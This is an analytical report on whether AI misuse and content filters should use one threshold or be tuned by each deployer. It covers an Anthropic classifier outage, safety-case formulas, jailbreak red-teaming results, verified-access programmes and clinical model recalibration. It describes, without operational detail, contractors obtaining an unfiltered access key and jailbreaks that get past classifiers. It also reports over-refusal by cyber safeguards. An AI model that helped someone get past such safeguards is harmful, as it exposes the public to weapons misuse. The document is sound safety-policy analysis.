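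Anthropic accidentally ran something close to a real test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its biology classifiers didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many worked for vendors with weak screening.

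Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biology, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is some evidence that a weak channel can stay open for a long time without being exploited, at least if few people know about it. However, contractors at the same kind of vendor exploited another flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use one of Anthropic's most capable models without biology classifiers for about two weeks.

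The more worrying finding for advocates of local control is that a provider lost track of its own filter for eleven months. Keeping track of thousands of thresholds chosen by other companies would be harder. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk assessment that didn't consider the contractor platforms. It has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

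### What a safety case measures

A claim such as "this model gives no serious help with weapons" often describes a model and its filters together. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary named after the document it discusses, gives the example of Fable 5, the public version of the invitation-only Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, or learned parameters, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Loosening those classifiers would make the public product more like the restricted one.

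Developers can defend such a claim with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for an imaginary developer:

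1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the system, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how long they take.
3. A separate team tests how much time account bans would add.
4. The developer converts this delay into an estimate of expected damage and compares it with a limit set in advance.

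The last step uses this formula:

expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time misusers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the damage with the AI assistant available and again without it, and the difference is the assistant's contribution. The safeguards enter through p(t):

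p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of hazardous requests a misuser makes per day with an unguarded model, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. In this risk model, the safeguards slow a project down, and risk falls because some people give up.

Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a misuser can use five a day. With an unguarded model, the project takes 12 days. If the red team needed a day to get each answer, the safeguards add 60 days, for a total of 72, and someone who gives up after 30 days never finishes. If a deployer then raises its threshold and each answer takes only a fifth of a day to extract, the total falls to 24 days and the same person finishes.

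A looser threshold doesn't change most of the inputs, including the damage from an attack, the patience of misusers and the abilities of the unguarded model. The number of attempts worldwide might also stay the same, though more of them could go to the deployment with the looser threshold. But E(r) changes, and the developer measured it only for the original filter. The estimated delay from bans also becomes unreliable, because a filter that flags fewer requests gives the developer fewer grounds to ban users.

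Local control also undermines two claims the argument rests on: that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for those in use, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support the second claim partly by arguing that nobody outside the developer seems both "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". But a deployer that controls the threshold is capable of removing them, and customer complaints give it a motive. The imaginary developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, which is harder if it first has to work out which local settings are affected.

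The argument doesn't strictly require the same threshold everywhere. If a deployer lowers the threshold and leaves the classifier alone, the filter blocks everything the tested version blocked and more, so the safety case still holds. Refitting the classifier is riskier, because the refitted version can be stricter on average and still pass requests that the original would have blocked.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so a developer can't know E(r) precisely even for the configuration it tested. That uncertainty makes small local changes look less important, since their effects may be smaller than the error in the estimate. It also means nobody can say with confidence how much loosening is safe.

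### Testing the filter that people actually use

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and each of them needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Anthropic warns that its later production classifiers are smaller and have a lower target for false positives, so they might be less robust than the challenge suggests. A deployer that raises a threshold to reduce false alarms makes a similar change, so its classifier might also be less robust than earlier tests suggest.

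Anthropic responded by testing again, on attacks collected through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The earlier classifiers scored 93.1% and the new ones 98.3%. Few deployers could do the equivalent, and a bank isn't going to do it for its help desk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report puts the bounty's top payment at $45,000 and the number of active participants at more than 100 a month.

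*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports another test of a configuration before release. The evaluation found that the model met or approached the limits for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, most notably radiological ones. The developer then retrained the model and updated its content moderation system. The paper recommends mitigation and retesting before broad release of any model that exceeds the limits.

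Local additions can also look more effective than they are. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined biology assistants with extra controls downstream of the provider's own filter. Two of the combined systems seemed good at separating hazardous requests from similar harmless ones, but the provider's block contributed 55.3 percentage points of this separation and the added controls contributed −4.3 and 0.0. The researchers conclude that evaluators should test the whole path from user to answer. Their tests also give critics of uniform filters some support, because they could not rule out that the systems were denying 40% to 50% of the comparable harmless requests, above their limit of 20%.

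Government guidance allows central control but doesn't require it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards they plan to deploy, collect evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. A developer can't easily describe or reassess a filter that each customer has altered. But the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats safety cases as arguments about specific systems "in given deployment contexts". On that reading, a deployer could have a looser filter if someone made a separate case for it, though the cost of testing is the main obstacle.

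### Filters that deployers cannot change

Some providers already apply this reasoning to part of their filtering. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, its documentation for developers who use the Gemini models, describes built-in filters for the most serious material, including child exploitation and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers cannot change these filters or turn them off, but they can turn off the separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, or choose a threshold for each.

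Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a video game developer who may want to allow more dangerous content in the dialogue, but harms such as content that endangers children are "always blocked and cannot be adjusted". For cloud customers, Google's *Safety and content filters* lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Leaked personal data often harms people outside the deployment too, so keeping that filter fixed fits the argument from private costs.

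Google's fixed and adjustable filters overlap. The adjustable "dangerous content" category includes instructions for weapons, and the built-in protections also cover dangerous weapons, so a deployer can switch off only one of the two layers of protection on the subject. Google also does not advocate uniformity in general, since it gives deployers almost complete control over content filters.

Anthropic applies a common standard to its biology classifiers across companies that resell its models. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it promises classifiers that are "consistent across environments". It sends identical test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to verify that all three block the same content.

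Even so, Anthropic exempts some users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block, after vetting them manually. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and the classifiers aren't required for users of a version for cleared US government staff. Since November 2025, it has exempted individual employees of large organisations rather than everyone in them. Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that a misuser will gain access through one of these accounts. This practice is better described as central control than as one threshold for everyone, because exemptions depend on who the user is and Anthropic, not the deployer, grants them.

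### Shared blind spots

Critics of uniformity reply that a wording that fools one copy of a filter fools every copy, so using a variety of filters might limit the damage. Suppose 20 deployments each miss 5% of harmful requests, and someone sends the same request to all of them.

| | Identical filters | Independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deployments that pass it | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one passes it | 5% | 64% |
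| Chance that all 20 pass it | 5% | almost zero |

The 64% is 1 − 0.95²⁰. Variety doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes them less likely to happen together. That helps when the damage grows with the number of deployments that fail, as when someone tries to flood 20 social apps with abuse. It makes things worse when an attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to get instructions for a weapon.

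The 5% in the left-hand column is too low, though, because people reword their requests. If 20 rewordings each had an independent 5% chance of getting past a single shared filter, the chance that at least one succeeded would again be 64%. Separate filters would still give people more chances. Five rewordings at each of 20 independent filters make 100 attempts, with a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true figures would be lower in both cases.

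Moving thresholds doesn't create this kind of variety anyway. If 20 deployers use the same classifier with different thresholds, the classifier still ranks every request in the same order. Any harmful request that the strictest filter misses also gets past the other 19. A misuser who tries all 20 gets no more through than one who uses only the most lenient. Recalibrating a misuse classifier locally therefore creates a weakest deployment without protecting anyone against a shared failure. To get different blind spots, deployers would need to refit the classifier or use different ones.

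Deployments that share a classifier also share its weaknesses, but one repair can then cover all of them. In an experiment, Anthropic generated variations on known attacks and trained its classifier on them, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into production could take days. False positives on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. If deployers had set their own thresholds, they might have to reset them after each repair, because the same score could mean something different after retraining.

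Anthropic also found that many jailbreaks exploit "overlapping weaknesses", so fixing a known one may also block others that nobody has discovered. By February 2026 it knew of no publicly available jailbreak that worked across the whole range of questions its upgraded classifiers were meant to block. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers had reported privately, and a shared weakness leaves every deployment vulnerable until it is fixed. Anthropic had earlier predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. If a shared filter were vulnerable on one day in ten, all 20 deployments would be vulnerable on that day. With 20 independent filters, each vulnerable on one day in ten, a misuser could expect to find at least one vulnerable on 88% of days.

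## The case for local adjustment within central limits

Google locks some filters and lets deployers control others, which is already a compromise between uniform and local settings. People who defend this middle position want the provider to set a minimum level of protection and let deployers adjust their filters above it. They accept that a deployer knows its own users better than the provider does, but they want the minimum because a deployer's private costs can lead it to set its threshold too high.

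The limit matters a great deal because many deployers would choose the most lenient setting it allows. In the earlier example, a deployer chose a 25% cut-off based on its private costs, while the right cut-off based on society's costs was 0.1%. If the provider offered a range, that deployer would pick the most lenient setting, as would any competitor with similar costs. The provider therefore has to set a limit that it would accept across many deployments at once.

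### Content filters with a permitted range

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs classifiers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and each one rates text as safe or as low, medium or high in severity. By default, the system blocks text rated medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters* (December 2025 version), every customer can make a filter stricter, so that it also blocks low-severity text, or more lenient, so that it blocks only high-severity text. They can choose different settings for each category, and for users' prompts and the model's answers.

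A customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label text without blocking anything. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones at the time. The loosest setting available to most new customers therefore still blocked high-severity text. Google, by contrast, lets developers switch its adjustable filters off.

Microsoft also lets a deployer specify a different filter configuration with each text request. If an education company knows whether a user is a teacher or a pupil, it could give teachers a more lenient setting. This would solve part of the problem of having different groups within one deployment.

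The arrangement has two weaknesses as a floor. First, Microsoft defines the floor by the classifier's own labels, so the filter blocks whatever it rates as high but isn't guaranteed to catch any particular share of the harmful text in a given population. Microsoft recommends that customers measure the effect of their filters, but it doesn't require test results before they choose a more lenient severity level. Second, any customer can switch off the separate jailbreak detector without approval. Jailbreaks can lead to harm outside the deployment, so the argument from private costs would support locking that detector before the filter for violent fiction.

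### Relaxed safeguards for verified users

For misuse classifiers, Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. The base-rate correction explains why this can make sense. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests about exploiting software flaws is harmful among all users, but only 1 in 50,000 among verified security staff. A request with a 50% chance of being harmful when the sender is unknown would have about a 2% chance when it comes from verified security staff.

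Two of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* cover penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer systems |
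| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID, and organisations supply registration details. The requirements rise with the tier. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it runs background checks and controls outbound network traffic, and give evidence of its testing work, such as an accreditation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

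Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about pathogens faces the same biology classifiers as before. By default, Anthropic also keeps members' data and has people review automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support that review, so most organisations that use Claude there can't join.

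OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for penetration testing and advanced vulnerability research. It was needed partly because of OpenAI's own caution. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, with some friction for harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

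OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests at each access tier, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the system-level filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. So nearly all the refusals on these requests came from the main model, and changing a classifier's threshold would not have helped much. The filters may matter more for ordinary defensive work, which Blue is meant for and this test didn't cover.

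OpenAI has been slower to relax safeguards on its newer models. In late November 2026, Blue access reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra kept their standard safeguards unless the organisation had Red approval, according to OpenAI. This fits the rule of setting thresholds by the harm that errors cause, because a miss does more harm when the model is more capable. Approved users also have to turn the relaxed settings on. Individual members need a physical security key as well, according to OpenAI's setup instructions.

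OpenAI has gone further in biology with a small group of research organisations. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and released without automated real-time blocking. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looks for misuse using classifiers, account-level signals and sometimes specialist review, and it can revoke access. A misuse classifier that only raises flags disrupts honest researchers very little, but it doesn't stop a user from reading a harmful answer.

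Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology accept similar duties. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company asks applicants to confirm that they have a named person in charge of insider threats, and applicants agree to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

These programmes adjust safeguards for known people, a narrower group than a deployment population. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in customer-facing products, although it points companies with such products to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for some security services, but not yet for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. A company with a public chatbot for security students therefore couldn't use either programme to relax the filter for those students.

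### Changes approved in advance

A deployer that has verified who its users are still needs to determine how far to move a threshold and how to tell if the move was a mistake. US medical regulators have a procedure for questions of this kind.

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new review for each retraining. In 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan for review along with the device, and it covers three things:

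1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. For each change, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new review, but only if the change passes its tests and doesn't give the device a new purpose. The maker of a sepsis alarm could, for example, get permission to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stayed above a stated level. In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether a change will apply to every device or vary between sites, so a plan can include recalibration for individual hospitals.

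A provider could ask deployers for similar plans, but it would lack the regulator's independence because it earns money from the deployers whose plans it reviews. This is less of a problem for content filters than for misuse classifiers, because a bad content filter mostly harms the deployer's own users, who can complain or leave.

### A plan for a violence filter

Consider a platform for crime novelists that receives a million requests a month. The default violence filter flags 6% of them, mostly murder scenes, and the platform wants to bring that down to 2%. With invented numbers, its plan could look like this:

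| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Move the violence threshold; no refitting, and no change to other categories |
| Floor | The filter flags at least 821 of 1,000 harmful items in the provider's test set |
| Local test for false alarms | Label 800 harmless requests; the filter flags at most 16 |
| Local test for misses | Label 500 requests that the new threshold would release; at most 4 are harmful |
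| Monitoring | Label 500 newly released requests every week |
| Rollback | Return to the default if 10 or more of the 500 are harmful, or if the platform changes its main model |
| Expected effect | About 40,000 fewer blocks a month, with fewer than 800 harmful requests among those released |

The floor of 821 comes from a target sensitivity of 80%. A filter with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would flag about 800 of the 1,000 test items, but chance could add or subtract about 25. It would reach 821 only about one time in twenty. The provider needs to run this test only once for each version of the classifier, because raising a threshold can only lower sensitivity. Every deployer can then look up the highest permitted threshold.

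The sample size for measuring false alarms follows a rule of thumb from Cisco, the networking and security company, which calls for about 16/p harmless examples, where p is the target false-positive rate. With that many examples, the measured rate falls within 50% of the true one about 95% of the time. For a small p and a sample of n, the margin of error is roughly 2 × √(p/n). Setting this equal to p/2 gives n = 16/p. A 2% target needs 800 examples, while a 0.1% target needs 16,000. Even with 800 examples, a measured rate of 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 3%.

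To test for misses, the platform labels only requests that score between the old threshold and the new one, since the change affects no others. Suppose the provider decides that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The change is then worth making if fewer than 1 in 50 (2%) of the released requests are harmful. Suppose also that the change passes the test if a sample of 500 of these requests contains four or fewer harmful ones. If the true share were 2%, the change would pass only about 3% of the time. If it were 0.5%, the change would pass about 89% of the time. The provider should set the ratio of 49 itself, because a deployer that chose its own ratio could justify almost any threshold.

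The rollback rule needs a wider margin than the entry test, or chance variation in the samples would keep switching the filter back. Fewer than one weekly sample in a thousand would contain ten or more harmful requests if the true share were 0.5%, compared with more than 99% of samples if it were 4%. A change of main model also triggers a rollback, because Liu and colleagues found that the same guard's calibration error can be several times higher on one chatbot's answers than on another's.

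New versions of the classifier cause a similar problem, since a threshold of 0.7 may be much stricter after retraining. Cisco addresses this by converting raw scores to a fixed scale on which each point represents a particular false-positive rate. Each new version has its own conversion, so a customer who chose to block about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests keeps that rate as long as harmless traffic changes little. But sensitivity could fall while the false-positive rate stays fixed, so the provider would still need to repeat the central test.

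The same plan would be hard to carry out for a misuse classifier. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the deployer would have to label about 3,000 released requests and find none of them harmful. It would also need labellers who can recognise a step towards a weapon.

### Deployers that the range doesn't help

Advocates of local control object that a narrow range of thresholds helps least when the filter is poorly suited to its users. If the default flagged 30% of the novelists' requests and the highest permitted threshold cut this to 20%, the platform would still be nearly useless. The image-prompt filter that Kim and colleagues tested had trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in Chicano English, so no threshold, even one outside the range, would have solved the problem. Refitting the filter might have worked, but the plan above forbids it.

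The route to an exception also favours large organisations. An independent security researcher can apply only for the lowest tier at Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers, but it offers the programme only to select institutions that have service agreements with it. Even the novelists' plan requires 26,000 labels a year, about as many texts as Tan and colleagues used to train a classifier for Singapore.

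Defenders of the middle position can reply that the provider is free to improve the classifier itself. Anthropic did so with a change for all users that cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%. But the change didn't help every group equally. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A biology student probably noticed the improvement much more than a virologist did.

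The provider could also widen the range where outsiders have little at stake, as with violent fiction. It could even permit refitting, as medical plans do, if each refitted version had to pass the central test, though this would take more testing than a new threshold does. If one kind of deployer keeps asking for exceptions, the provider learns where its training data is sparse. These replies seem fairly convincing for content filters, but they offer much less help to a virologist at a small institute, who needs someone to check her credentials.

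### Routine approvals and floors that don't hold

Advocates of uniformity worry about what happens to the checks as exceptions multiply. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to extend its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven. If a reviewer wrongly accepted 5% of dishonest applications and judged each one afresh, a dishonest applicant who applied ten times would have a 40% chance of getting in. Checking earlier applications should lower that chance, but it takes time.

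Genuine credentials don't prove good intentions either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A check on their profession wouldn't have ruled these people out, though the case isn't evidence that verified accounts in particular are unsafe. An outsider could also steal a verified user's access.

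The tiers are a partial answer, because they concentrate scrutiny on the most dangerous work and cap the number of people who can do it. A change plan also needs fewer approvals, since the reviewer agrees to the limits once. For this to work, the provider has to compare each new version's sensitivity with a fixed minimum. If it compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, ten approved changes could lower sensitivity by ten points without anyone agreeing to the total drop.

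A filter that meets the central floor in testing may be less sensitive on local traffic. Suppose half the harmful items in the test set are open abuse, of which the filter catches 98%, and half are coded insults, of which it catches 68%. Its overall sensitivity is 83%, enough to pass. In a deployment where 90% of the abuse is coded, the same filter at the same threshold catches about 71%. Real differences can be larger. In Foo and Khoo's tests, OpenAI's moderation service caught 56% of the harmful comments in Singlish.

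A uniform threshold has the same weakness, and nobody checks it locally. The novelists' plan wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it samples only requests that the old threshold blocked and the new one would release. It would miss harmful requests that already scored below the old threshold. To measure sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the platform would need about 62 harmful examples. It could find them by labelling about 3,100 random requests if 1 request in 50 is harmful, but would have to label about 620,000 if only 1 in 10,000 is.

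Providers have easier ways to make the floor more meaningful. They could set a minimum for each type of harm, so that a classifier can't make up for poor results on coded insults with good results on open abuse. They could also accept test sets, such as Foo and Khoo's Singlish comments, from people who know a population well. A filter that catches 56% of harmful Singlish would fail an 80% floor before any deployer had changed its threshold, and the provider would then have to lower the default threshold in Singapore or retrain the classifier.

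## When local updating has improved clinical models

People on every side of this debate tend to assume that fitting a filter to local data makes it more accurate, at least by the deployer's own measure. Medicine is a better place to test that assumption than content moderation, because hospitals eventually learn the true outcomes. Local updating has often helped clinical models, but how much it helped and which kind of update worked depended on what was wrong with the original model.

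### COVID-19 models in four hospital trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, built a model for each of four English hospital trusts to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients. Each model was a small neural network that used blood tests and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. The researchers then tested each model at the other three trusts unchanged, with its threshold reset using local patients, and after fine-tuning (further training) on local data. They aimed for a sensitivity of 85% and checked the predictions against laboratory tests for the virus.

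The table gives averages over the three imported models at each trust.

| Receiving trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, local threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC, unchanged → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% | 0.866 → 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% | 0.869 → 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% | 0.860 → 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.915 → 0.925 |

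The unchanged models already ranked patients well, so their main problem was their thresholds. In Birmingham they missed 29% of infected patients on average, and a local threshold cut this to 12%. Local thresholds also made the imported models' sensitivity more similar. At Oxford, the confidence intervals for sensitivity ranged from 64% to 83% across unchanged models from different sites, and from 78% to 83% once the models had local thresholds.

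Local thresholds brought the models closer to the researchers' target of 85% sensitivity, but they also produced more false alarms, as lower thresholds do. Getting closer to the target was a real benefit, even though the models were no better at recognising COVID-19.

Fine-tuning raised AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.020, and it required access to the model's internal weights and half of the receiving trust's training data. Models that the trusts trained from scratch on all their own data had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned imported models everywhere except Bedfordshire, which had only 85 infected patients to train on. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.925 there, compared with 0.902 for the locally trained model. This comparison was based on 29 infected test patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

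The local thresholds still missed the 85% target by five or six points at Oxford and Portsmouth. At Oxford, this is likely because the researchers set the threshold with patients from before the pandemic and from its first wave, then tested it on patients from the second wave.

### Emergency departments with different habits

Choosing a threshold could do much less to improve the models in Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), *Prediction across healthcare settings*. These models predicted early in an emergency visit whether the patient would be admitted to the hospital. The data covered 288,962 visits to children's hospitals in Boston (19% admitted) and Los Angeles (8%), and to South Shore Hospital, a general hospital in Massachusetts (27%).

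Models moved unchanged from one hospital to another had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.85, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for models trained on the hospital's own data. In one of the worst cases, the Los Angeles model flagged 10% of the patients admitted in Boston at a threshold that also flagged 10% of those sent home, which is no better than picking patients at random. Boston's own model found 68% of admissions at the same false-positive rate.

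In earlier work, Barak-Corren and colleagues had found predictors of admission that reflected a hospital's own routines. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test strongly predicted admission because doctors there ordered it as part of a standard set for the critically ill. At another, a recorded height predicted admission because staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. These signals may not predict admission at a hospital with different routines.

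The researchers also tested a model they call "calibrated", which had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92. They built it by taking the 20 most useful predictors from one hospital and training a new model with them on another hospital's data, which is refitting and goes far beyond recalibration.

This study also gives some support to a uniform filter, because a single model trained on data from all three hospitals did as well as the three separate local ones. But pooling doesn't always work this well. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on data from all four trusts had a lower AUROC than the average model imported without changes at three of them, and about the same at Birmingham.

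### Correcting the level and keeping the ranking

Some models rank patients acceptably but predict too many or too few cases overall, and a provider's average figures can hide this error. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins that was tested in 12 studies. On average, it predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which looks nearly perfect. But the results varied so much between studies that the ratio in a new population could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72.

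Riley and colleagues also give the clearest example of a simple update improving calibration. Researchers tested a model of survival after breast cancer in eight countries and measured its calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For a new country, the plausible range of slopes was 0.41 to 1.58. When the researchers re-estimated the baseline death rate for each country and left the weight of every predictor unchanged, the range narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08. The relationships between the predictors and survival were evidently similar in all eight countries, and it was mainly the baseline death rate that needed local adjustment.

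Populations also change over time. One US model predicts whether a patient will die within a year of a lung transplant and helps decide who receives donor lungs. It was updated only twice between 2005 and 2015. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* estimates what would have happened if the model had been updated every quarter from 2010 to 2015. The study followed one national registry over time, so it provides more evidence about drift than about differences between hospitals.

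The starting model came from transplants in 2007 to 2009, when 17.8% of patients died within a year. Over the next six years the figure was 13.2%. If nothing else had changed, the base-rate correction would have multiplied every patient's odds of death by about 0.70, so that a predicted risk of 30% became about 23%. The researchers instead estimated the adjustment from each quarter's deaths. They compared the results using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened:

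Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted risk for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
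| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

The simplest update achieved all of the available improvement, while refitting achieved none and made the ranking worse. A slope of 0.02 means that the differences between the refitted model's predictions were about fifty times too large on the logit scale.

An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each number the refit had to estimate. One of the predictors was a sharp rise in creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. In seven of the 24 quarters no patient had one, so the data from those quarters contained no information about its effect. The refit did better when each update used two years of patients, with roughly 480 deaths. Its Brier score fell to 0.113 and its slope rose to 0.76, but it still only matched the one-number adjustment.

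The researchers also used a series of statistical tests to choose the size of each update, much as the Dutch heart-valve study did. On a single quarter's data, the tests led to a full refit five times, and the Brier score was 0.116. Such tests evidently don't protect a model when the sample is this small, though they are a sensible precaution.

The gain from updating the intercept is less impressive than it looks in the table. Giving every patient the same 13.2% risk would have scored about 0.115. The old model did worse than that, and the updated one only slightly better, because neither could rank these patients well. The simulation also had outcomes earlier than a hospital would. It used each quarter's deaths to update the model for the next quarter, although a hospital has to wait a year to know which patients survived that long.

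### A vendor replaces a fixed model with a tunable one

The closest medical parallel to a provider's safety classifier is probably the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals used this first version with the same fixed weights.

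Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies by outside researchers and found an AUROC of 0.65, with results for individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In one of those studies, at the University of Michigan, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

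In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a study of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, so those readings were less useful for detecting it. Base-rate correction can't solve that, because the patients without sepsis also differ from those at other hospitals.

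In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it before switching it on. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

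| Second version, after local tuning | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

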